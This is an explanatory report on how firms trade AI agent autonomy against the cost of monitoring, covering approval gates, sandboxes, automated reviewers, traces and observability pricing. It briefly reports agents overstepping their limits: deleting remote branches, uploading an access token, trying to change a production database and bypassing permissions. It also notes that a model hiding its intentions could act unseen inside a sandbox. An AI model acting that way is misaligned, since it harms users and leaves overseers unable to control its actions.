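# How firms budget between AI agent autonomy and the cost of monitoring

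## What counts as autonomy and what counts as monitoring cost?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools. As well as answering in text like a chatbot, it can run code, send a message, issue a refund or change a customer's record. The model picks an action, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. This loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Each use of a tool is one action, which developers also call a tool call.

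An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must step in. Its monitoring overhead is everything the firm spends, in money, computing, staff time and delay, on controls, which are measures that limit, check or record what the agent does. People usually state this overhead as a share of the cost of running the agent. Most firms settle somewhere between an agent that stops for permission every minute, which saves little labour, and one that never stops, which can do a lot of damage before anyone looks. Neither autonomy nor overhead has a standard unit, and whether overhead has to rise in step with autonomy or can rise more slowly depends a good deal on how one counts the two.

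### One task and its controls

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, runs in a programmer's terminal. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent might do when a user types "fix the failing tests". It might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Permission rules apply first. These are written instructions that allow a type of action, block it, or require the agent to ask before taking it. If a rule allows the test command, the agent can run the test suite without waiting, both at the start and at the end of the repair. Under the decision order in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions, also lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project folder without review. The whole repair could therefore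 finish without a person or a second model checking any action. In Manual mode, the agent would stop before the edit and before most commands that no rule covers. Each stop is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for permission.

Suppose the tests for the repair need a missing program, and the agent proposes to download an install script from a website and run it. In auto mode, that proposal goes to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that approves, blocks or flags actions in place of a person. Claude Code's reviewer blocks downloading and running code by default and returns a reason, so the agent can look for another way. It would normally let the agent install a package that the project already lists. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

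A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It enforces these limits without judging the agent's actions, so a download fails if the sandbox has no network access. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies heavily on sandboxing. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's in-house setup, in which the agent works freely inside set folders but needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar website. Either a person or a model can give that approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the model option as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits don't change.

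*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask in the other three. The reviewer never examined the 9,280 sandboxed actions. Skipping them saves money, but a model that hides its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

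The software can also write a trace, a stored step-by-step record of one agent run. In Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, a trace begins with the user's prompt and lists every model request and tool call under it. For each tool call, it records the wait for permission and the execution time separately. Recording an agent's steps, inputs, outputs and costs so that people can reconstruct what it did is called observability. A trace doesn't stop the agent from doing anything, but it may be the only way to learn afterwards why the agent tried to access a particular website.

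The remaining two controls, evaluation and red-teaming, take place outside the task. Evaluation means scoring an agent's work, either offline on a fixed test set or online on live traffic. It excludes tests the agent reruns to check its own repair, which are part of the task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams interviewed have a second model score the agent's answers, then send the low-confidence ones to experts and spot-check a sample of the rest. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before others do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that before Anthropic made auto mode the default, it had the safety company Apollo Research spend two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

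Two numbers describe how well a control works: its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it stops, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it stops or flags. Reducing false alarms tends to lower the catch rate too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in tests. Adding a slower second check cut that to 0.4%, but the catch rate on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions fell from about 93% to 83%.

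### Three dimensions of autonomy

The length of a run, in minutes or actions, is the easiest dimension of autonomy to measure and also the easiest to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and reports a median of about 45 seconds. The paper calls this an imperfect proxy, since a faster model does the same work in less time and so looks less autonomous.

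Range of permissions covers which systems the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo what the agent did. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to reverse, but Anthropic offers no such undo for actions on remote databases or live deployments. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent fleet taking a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones.

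An agent can score high on one dimension and low on another. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes a software agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write to files or reach external systems. Such an agent could run all night, choosing every step itself, and leave nothing to undo in the morning. Give the same agent permission to deploy its fixes and a run of ten seconds can take down a website. (IMDA reserves the word "autonomy" for the agent's freedom to decide how to proceed, and treats range and reversibility as separate risk factors. The broader sense is more useful for budgeting, because all three affect how much watching an agent needs.)

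Dayos, a business-automation company that IMDA describes, set its controls by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between business systems, the agent writes a diagnosis and an engineer must sign off before anything happens. People handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Most of the recurring human attention therefore goes to the middle group, and more password resets would add very little to it.

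### What a firm pays for

| Cost | What it buys | Where it usually lands |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Automated reviewers, model-based scoring | The AI bill, often mixed with the agent's own usage |
| Records | Storage for traces, observability licences | Cloud and software budgets |
| Staff minutes | Reading and answering approval requests, audits | Salaries |
| Delay | Nothing; the agent or its user waits | Slower work, with no budget line |
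| Fixed costs | Policies, sandbox set-up, test sets, red-teaming | Outside fees are visible; employees' time sits in salaries |

Computing seems like the easiest monitoring cost to measure, but the amount a user records depends on who pays for it. Each check by Claude Code's reviewer sends part of the session's record and the proposed action to a model. Anthropic counts separate reviewer calls toward usage on business accounts that pay by the token, a fragment of text. Shell commands and network operations account for most of the reviewer's usage, since reads and ordinary edits skip the check. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several subscription plans for the reviewer. Those users' recorded monitoring costs fell, but the checks still used as much computing as before, and Anthropic paid for it.

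The cost of recording an agent's activity depends on how much detail a firm keeps. Tracing in Claude Code is off by default. When it is on, the records leave out the text of prompts and the content of tool calls unless an administrator chooses to include them. Anthropic warns that labels with many distinct values raise storage costs, and it advises against using the most detailed tracing in production because it produces so much data.

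AI budgets rarely include the staff time spent on approvals, though it can cost more than the software. In manual mode, each of the 720 boundary-crossing actions in OpenAI's snapshot would have interrupted someone for approval. At an assumed thirty seconds each, the approvals would have taken six hours of a programmer's time. When monitoring cost is given as a percentage of the computing bill, how much it matters depends on the size of that bill. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the experts who would otherwise do the work. If so, an automated reviewer that doubles a tiny computing bill may add a trivial amount, while a few minutes of a senior engineer's time could cost more than the entire bill.

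Delay is even harder to count, because it only matters if somebody needed the result. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 15 could work in the background, some of them in hourly or overnight batches. An overnight job can tolerate a few seconds of automated review on every action, but a single question to a person at one in the morning can stall it until someone answers. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at a customer firm describes work across several code repositories that used to stall on requests for folder access. A firm that switched tracing on could measure such waits from the permission timings, but it would still have to decide what an idle hour was worth.

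Fixed costs come before the agent's first action, though some recur. Two of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling data for test sets. Sandboxes need new configuration whenever the agent gains a capability, which is why Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance". Prompts and evaluations also tend to be fitted to one model's behaviour, so an upgrade can mean redoing part of the work.

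### Why the accounts are incomplete, and what stands in for them

No firm publishes a complete account of what it spends on monitoring its agents. Secrecy is part of the reason. Pan and colleagues found that companies treat their production agents as proprietary, which limited who would take part in the study. Even a firm willing to publish its costs would struggle to add them up, because they sit in several budgets and many also serve other purposes. OpenAI uses the same Codex logs to investigate security alerts and to see which tools its staff are adopting, so any split of the cost of storing them would be arbitrary. The Dayos case includes a precise figure for savings on old software licences, $121,000 a year, but none for the cost of the engineers' sign-offs or the audits.

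Four kinds of partial evidence remain, of which developers' usage data is by far the largest in scale. Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions from its customers' agents, along with Claude Code sessions. However, the data cover only one company's models, and sampling by action gives extra weight to jobs with many steps. Claude classified the data, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures are upper bounds on the oversight Anthropic could observe. They leave out any reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems, which Anthropic cannot see. Developers also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic reports its safety tests of auto mode in a product announcement, where it also mentions that business users who adopted the mode ship about 25% more code changes. Those users chose the mode themselves and may well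 have been busier already.

Academics who study practitioners have less of a sales motive, but they also have far less data. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, but only 86 had a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results come from much smaller groups, such as the 31 answers on evaluation methods. The team recruited through Berkeley events, social media and its own professional contacts, and set out to study successful deployments, so firms that tried an agent and gave up are mostly missing. The answers also date from 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology.

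Vendor-funded surveys reach more people. LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, surveyed about 1,300 professionals in 2024. Vendors tend to recruit people who already know their products and to ask about what they sell, so these surveys probably overstate how common monitoring is. Respondents also report what they remember or intend, which might differ from what their firms were billed.

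Incident records come closest to measuring the harm that controls are meant to prevent. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents overstepping, including cases where an agent deleted a set of remote code branches, uploaded a programmer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. Outsiders see only the examples the company picks, not the number of runs without incident. A more serious problem is that logs include only the incidents somebody noticed, so a firm that halved its monitoring might well record fewer the next year. Anthropic's 52 test cases, for example, came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards.

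## How much autonomy do firms give their agents?

Most agents work in short bursts with a person nearby, while a small share run for much longer without anyone approving their actions. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which used data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session from start to finish, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming. The API carries more varied work, but Anthropic sees it one action at a time and can't reliably join separate requests into a session, so the study's run lengths come from Claude Code alone.

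### How long agents run

The study timed turns, the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before publication. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be due to a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

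The line climbed smoothly over those months, even as new models came out. If ability alone were driving longer runs, the line should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. For comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models' abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

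Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR's five hours measures task difficulty and turn length measures elapsed time. METR's figure is also based on a 50% success rate, and most firms would want a rate much closer to 100% before letting a five-hour job run unwatched. The tasks a model can complete that reliably are shorter.

Counting actions instead of minutes removes the effect of model speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. People who seemed expert in the task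 got about 12 actions from each prompt, against five for novices, so the users best able to judge the work also delegated more of it.

The best numbers on agents that firms have put into production come from Pan and colleagues, who received 60 answers about how many steps a deployed system runs before a person intervenes. In 68% of cases the answer was ten steps at most, and 47% reported fewer than five. With only 60 answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, before allowing for who chose to respond. Ten steps is surprisingly close to the ten actions per prompt in Claude Code, given how different the two sources are, though a step in the survey may not match an action exactly. Prototypes and research systems in the same survey ran for longer, which suggests that teams shorten runs before putting agents into production.

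### How closely people supervise them

When Anthropic collected its February data, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings (the default has since moved to automated review). Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approval, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

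Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every edit has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but other explanations also fit. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was opening about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automation from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder projects.

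Few of the interruptions look like safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came when users had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate therefore roughly indicates whether somebody is paying attention, but it is a poor measure of how many harmful actions they prevent.

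The agent also limits its own runs by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% sought approval before an action. These questions add almost nothing to computing costs, but someone has to be available to answer them. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

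Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled. This is the closest the study comes to showing people stepping in less while results improve. But these users work for the company that makes the tool, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Better models could also have reduced the need to intervene without anyone deciding to grant more autonomy.

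The API data cover other firms' agents. Of the 998,481 sampled actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. Apparent involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who approve less.

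Complex work can be low-risk, though. Anthropic had Claude score the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, which fits the finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The scores are useful only for comparing actions. Anthropic can't tell whether an action was real, but it suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, so the true share of dangerous work could be even lower.

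### Why production teams choose short runs

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents' autonomy on purpose. Reliability was their biggest development problem, and they dealt with it mostly by designing more constrained systems around the models they had.

Long runs are risky because errors compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes. It would then complete ten steps without error about 82% of the time, and a hundred steps about 13% of the time. Several teams set a hard cap on steps or model requests, usually by rule of thumb. Interviewees said they limited steps because their problems were complex, the agents' plans varied unpredictably, and long runs took too much time.

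Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each step, but the order and goals stay the same. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in sandboxes with rigorous automated checks.

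Restricting permissions was another common choice. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams kept their agents in sandboxes or simulations, and another built a simplified interface that hides the production system. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

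Loosening these limits is hard because teams often have no quick way to tell whether the agent was right. Teams can check code quickly by compiling it and running tests, but they may only discover a wrong insurance decision through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions.

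Human checking fills much of that gap. In the survey, 74% of respondents with deployed systems evaluated them by having experts, operators or users check the outputs. The paper's summary says these systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation, which slightly overstates the evidence. Only 31 people answered, they could choose several methods, and 52% chose scoring by a second model. The survey shows that human checking was the most common method, but not how much of the checking people did. Its prevalence helps explain the short runs, because an agent has to stop for review if only a person can tell whether its output is right.

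### What executives report

Surveys of senior managers seem to show that full autonomy is rare, though this depends on how one reads them. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a report from a company that sells observability software, 13% of respondents were building only autonomous agents, 23% were building only agents that people supervise, and 64% were building both. So 77% were building at least some autonomous agents. In that figure, an agent that tidies up log files counts the same as one that issues refunds, and the agents being built may not be running yet.

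The report's 69% figure for human verification is harder to interpret. Dynatrace describes it in one place as the share of agents' decisions that a person verifies, and in another as the share of respondents whose organisations have people validate decisions. A firm that checks one decision in fifty would count fully towards the second figure but would greatly lower the first. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs among their validation measures, so a 69% check rate across all decisions looks doubtful.

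Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) surveyed 100 senior technology leaders in early 2026, all at firms with at least 1,000 employees. Battery is an investment firm with stakes in software companies. In the report's chart, 48% chose "human in the loop", which broadly means that a person makes the decisions, and 31% chose "human on the loop", which broadly means that a person oversees the agent as it acts. Another 14% described people as orchestrators of systems of agents, and 6% chose fully autonomous systems. The report's summary gives different totals, with 70% in or on the loop, compared with 79% in the chart, and 5% expecting full autonomy, compared with 6%.

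Dynatrace's 77% and Battery's 6% can both be true, because Dynatrace's respondents could report several kinds of agent, while Battery's options describe a company's overall way of working. For example, a bank with one unsupervised agent that sorts emails and thirty supervised agents could answer both surveys truthfully and be in Dynatrace's 77% but not Battery's 6%.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 people by the technology publication VentureBeat on whether their organisations let agents put changes into live systems based on automated tests, without human review. Of the respondents, 27% said their organisations already did so for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 20% said they were working towards it within a year. Another 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% had no autonomous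 agents.

Among the organisations with autonomous agents, the share allowing or preparing for unreviewed changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A month is a short time for so many firms to rethink their engineering plans, and each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members, so some of the drop may reflect who answered. August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but Plumb notes that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%.

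### Why usage data and surveys seem to disagree

Only one turn in a thousand lasts as long as 45 minutes, so that figure is compatible with a ten-step limit. Other differences come from what each source covers. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Code is unusually easy to test, compare and review before release. Coding data therefore shows how much autonomy people grant when results are easy to check, and law firms or hospitals may not grant autonomy in the same way.

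Even technical workers mostly say they supervise agents closely. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 63% of technologists said they rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously. The survey sampled 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries, according to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). About 60% said agents could not make unapproved system changes. This is consistent with Claude Code users turning on full auto-approval in 20% to 40% of sessions, because most of their sessions still involved some manual approval.

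Individuals' choices can also differ from the firm's policy, and a programmer can change the level of supervision from one session to the next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. An executive answering a survey may know the official rule but not how closely employees supervise their agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the policy states. Surveys of policy could therefore understate autonomy even when everyone answers honestly.

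Question wording can produce very different results within a single company. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied eleven teams in a software organisation using two versions of a questionnaire. One version let respondents tick the kinds of work AI could carry out, and 32 out of 33 ticked at least one. The other asked about execution and human control. Of its ten respondents, one reported unsupervised execution, three reported execution with approval, two said no and four weren't sure. The first question didn't separate what a tool could do from what the respondent had used it for, so it is a poor measure of autonomy.

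The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. According to Stack Overflow, the share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in the year to May 2026. In its June study, Anthropic also found that operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October and April. Mistakes in live deployments are hard to undo, so this shift may mean that autonomy has grown in ways that turn length doesn't measure.

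Both of Anthropic's Claude Code data sets also leave out non-interactive use, where a program or schedule starts the agent and no person is present. According to the June study, this is a substantial share of activity. It probably includes much of the most autonomous work, so the short median turn is a poor guide to what agents do unattended.

### Autonomy outside software

In newer surveys of other industries, the authority firms give agents ranges from almost none to quite a lot. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), published in July by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, found that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to look-up access, which lets them retrieve information but not take actions. A wrong answer could still mislead the person who acts on it.

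A much larger survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics found that agents had more authority. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed said agents in their organisations could make or approve significant business decisions. While 83% of organisations allowed agents to do lower-risk internal work, 21% allowed an agent to start a financial transaction and 19% allowed one to sign a contract and carry it out. An organisation could presumably answer yes if only one of its agents had the relevant permission, and a person may still have to release a payment that an agent starts. Even so, permission to sign contracts is close to the most authority a business can give an agent, and far more than look-up access.

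Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates of autonomy. In a separate EY poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large listed companies in the United States, 91% used agents, and 85% of those users said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Neither result shows how much work those systems do or what they have permission to change, so both results are hard to compare with a limit of ten steps.

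Early evidence from the larger EY survey also suggests that firms with more monitoring are more willing to give agents autonomy. Only 6% of respondents said their organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. Within that group, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of other respondents. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Good controls may make firms more willing to grant autonomy, or firms that are enthusiastic about agents may simply grant more autonomy and spend more on monitoring. The group includes only about 105 organisations, and their willingness to remove an approval doesn't mean they have removed it.

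## What do firms spend on recording what agents do?

Firms that let agents act without approval rely on traces to find out afterwards what the agents did. At list prices, recording a ten-step run costs less than a cent, a small fraction of the model bill unless the agent is very cheap to run. But in surveys, many managers report that observability is one of the biggest costs of their agent projects. Most of this gap exists because the list prices and the surveys cover different costs.

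### How a trace becomes a bill

A trace consists of spans, each recording one step of the run. *Agent Observability*, product documentation from the monitoring company Datadog, describes traces that can also hold inputs, outputs, timings and errors. If a customer-service agent looks up an order, issues a refund and writes to the customer, its trace would have five spans, three for model calls (choosing the lookup, choosing the refund and writing the reply) and two for tool calls.

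Vendors charge for that trace differently. LangSmith, LangChain's observability product, charges for one trace, however many steps it contains. Datadog charges for the three model calls and records the tool calls free. Langfuse, an open-source rival to both, charges for six units, one for the trace and one for each step. OpenSearch, an open-source search project that promotes its own software as the cheaper option, says many older monitoring platforms charge by the gigabyte. Under that pricing, a refund trace with a forty-page contract costs far more than one with an order number.

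Keeping traces longer costs more. LangChain's *Pricing* lists 14 days of storage for an ordinary trace and 180 days for an extra fee. Datadog includes 15 days and sells up to 90, while Langfuse's Pro plan includes three years. Two weeks is enough to debug a recent release. But if an insurer learns of a wrong decision when a patient appeals two months later, a record kept for only two weeks will no longer be there to show how the agent reached it.

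On LangSmith, automated scoring moves a trace into the longer, 180-day storage tier by default, though Langfuse notes that customers can switch this off. Customers can also cap the number of traces in that tier, but LangChain warns that reaching the cap can stop features other than tracing. Those features include evaluators that extend storage, so a cap meant to control storage costs can turn off checks on the agent.

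LangSmith also charges $39 a month for each person with access, which makes it more expensive to let compliance staff or product managers read the traces. Langfuse's paid plans don't charge per person.

These prices can change quickly. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026) lists a rate of $2.50 per thousand for traces stored for a short period beyond the free allowance, up from $0.50. By late October, CostBench's *All LangSmith Plans & Pricing* listed about $5 per thousand. Over the same months, the longest storage period on LangSmith's standard plans fell from 400 days to 180.

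### Why agents leave more to record

According to OpenSearch, an ordinary web service produces one span, a few log lines and some updated counters when it handles a request. An agent doing a comparable job produces a record of its reasoning steps, the tokens used in each model call, and every tool call and document lookup.

The amount of recorded text can grow faster than the number of steps, because each model call typically repeats much of the run's history. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens and the trace stores each call's full input. The trace would hold 55,000 tokens for a run of ten calls (1,000 for the first call, 2,000 for the second, and so on) and about 5 million for a run of a hundred, over 90 times as much. Recording software can avoid most of this repetition by storing only what is new at each step, and some agents shorten their own history as they go. If a firm pays by the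 gigabyte and does neither, long runs would be disproportionately expensive to record.

Agents also create records outside their own traces, in the logs of the services they use. Nikhil Mungel leads AI research at the data-pipeline company Cribl, which sponsored RedMonk's interview with him, *Why AI Agents Are Blowing Up Your Telemetry Bill with Nikhil Mungel*. He says agents act more often than human operators do and send more requests to the services behind a product. If an agent checks 500 orders overnight, the order system may log 500 queries, and the cost of storing them is part of the firm's general observability bill. Mungel adds that coding agents have helped teams produce much more software, all of which needs monitoring.

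### The cost of tracing 100,000 runs

A hypothetical firm's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, each with ten model calls and ten tool calls. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of production teams allowed their agents at most ten steps before a person intervened. Five of the firm's employees need access to the traces, and the firm doesn't use automated scoring.

LangSmith's Plus plan would cost $645 for the month. The five seats cost $195 and include 10,000 traces, and the other 90,000 traces cost $450 at half a cent each. That rate comes from Langfuse, a competitor, but it matches CostBench's figure. Langfuse's Pro plan would cost $348. Each run uses 21 units, so 100,000 runs use 2.1 million. The $199 base fee covers the first 100,000 units, the next 900,000 cost $72, and the remaining 1.1 million cost $77.

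For the model bill, OpenSearch uses an illustrative $0.50 per agent run, which would come to $50,000 for the month. The 10% columns below assume the firm picks one run in ten at random and sends only those to the vendor.

| Plan and storage period | All runs | Share of model bill | 10% of runs | Share of model bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith Plus, 14 days | $645 | 1.3% | $195 | 0.4% |
| LangSmith Plus, 180 days | $895 | 1.8% | $220 | 0.4% |
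| Langfuse Pro, 3 years | $348 | 0.7% | $208 | 0.4% |

Recording 90% fewer runs cuts the 14-day LangSmith bill by 70% but the Langfuse bill by only 40%, because the seat charges and the base fee stay the same. Datadog's price would be in the same range as the other two. It charges $160 a month for the first 100,000 model calls. At the rates Langfuse lists for further calls, all one million calls would cost $475 with 15 days of storage or $875 with 90 days.

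The percentages depend heavily on the assumed model cost of fifty cents per run. At five cents per run, full tracing on LangSmith's 14-day plan would add about 13% to the model bill. Tracing would cost more than the model only if a run cost less than about two-thirds of a cent. That is possible for an agent that sorts short emails with a small model, but not for one that spends twenty minutes repairing code.

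Longer runs probably lower the share spent on recording. With a hundred model calls and a hundred tool calls per run, Langfuse's usage charge would rise almost tenfold, while LangSmith's would stay the same as long as the traces fit within its size limits. The model bill would rise at least tenfold, and by more if each call includes a growing history billed at full price.

Recording only a sample of runs saves little money here and loses a lot of evidence. If 0.8% of the firm's million tool calls a month are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, recording a random 10% of runs would save $450 on LangSmith or $140 on Langfuse, but leave about 7,200 irreversible actions unrecorded. LangChain describes a cheaper compromise in which the firm records every run for the short period and extends storage for a random 10% of runs or for those with errors. In this example, keeping 10% of runs for 180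 days would add $25.

Subscription prices don't include the labor of running the system. OpenSearch describes an engineer who spends a day each week maintaining the connections between five monitoring tools. At an assumed $100 an hour, this work would cost about $3,500 a month, more than five times the LangSmith bill.

### Benchmarks for software in general

Firms have been recording what their software does for much longer than they have used agents, so there are rules of thumb for what it should cost. The best known is that good observability costs 20–30% of a firm's infrastructure bill, meaning what it pays for servers, storage and networks. This figure comes from a 2018 blog post by the observability vendor Honeycomb. In Honeycomb's *How Much Should I Be Spending On Observability?* (2025), the same author admits that it was based on "absolutely no data", only personal experience and anecdotes,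 mostly from start-ups and mid-sized technology firms. The author had also acknowledged this in the original post, but analysts, start-ups and journalists kept citing the number.

The 2025 post lowers the estimate to 15–25%, based on what the author had seen many companies pay. A firm with a $100,000 infrastructure bill would probably pay at least $20,000 for observability, but a firm with a $100 million bill should pay less than $20 million. Analysts had told the author that a disciplined large enterprise could get down to 10%, though the author was still looking for evidence. *Why Does Observability Feel so Expensive?* (2026) cites a newer estimate from a webinar, where Honeycomb's Charity Majors put most companies at 20–25%, within a range of about 10% to 50%. The newer estimate is no better documented than the old one, and both come from Honeycomb, which sells observability.

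Grafana Labs, another vendor, found in its *Observability Survey 2025* (2025) that observability averaged 17% of spending on computing infrastructure, with a median of 10%. The median better describes a typical firm, because some respondents spent more on observability than on computing, which raised the mean. The figures come from 294 of the 1,255 survey responses, since the question was optional and Grafana Labs removed inconsistent answers. It recruited respondents through its own community and at industry events.

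Staff time may explain part of the gap between Grafana's median and Honeycomb's range. Honeycomb's author argues that people who report less than 15% have usually left out the cost of engineers' time. In Grafana's survey, 57% of organisations ran most or all of their observability tools themselves, which replaces licence fees with staff time, and respondents may well have counted only the fees.

These benchmarks are weak evidence about agents. Grafana's respondents answered between September 2024 and January 2025, when only 7% used observability for language models in production. It is also unclear whether an "infrastructure bill" includes payments to a model provider. Applying Grafana's 17% to the $50,000 model bill in the example would give a tracing budget of $8,500 a month, about 13 times LangSmith's price for the short storage period. In its next survey, of 1,363 people, Grafana Labs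 (2026) found that half expected to spend more on observability in the following year, mostly because more of the organisation was using it.

### Surveys about AI and agents

Apica (2026) reported that observability cost more than computing and infrastructure combined in 69% of agentic AI projects. The figure comes from a survey that the research firm Omdia ran for Apica, which sells software for filtering and routing monitoring data before a firm pays to store it. Omdia surveyed just over 300 IT decision-makers with authority over observability spending at enterprises in North America and Western Europe.

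Accounts differ on what that 69% measures. Apica's *The Agentic AI Telemetry Crisis* (2026), the web page offering the full report, gives it as a share of enterprises and compares observability with computing alone. Techstrong.it's *Survey Surfaces Massive Spike in Telemetry Data Being Generated in AI Era* gives it as a share of respondents but keeps the comparison with computing and infrastructure combined. A share of respondents seems the most likely reading, because Omdia surveyed people, and a share of projects would have required each respondent to compare the costs of every project separately.

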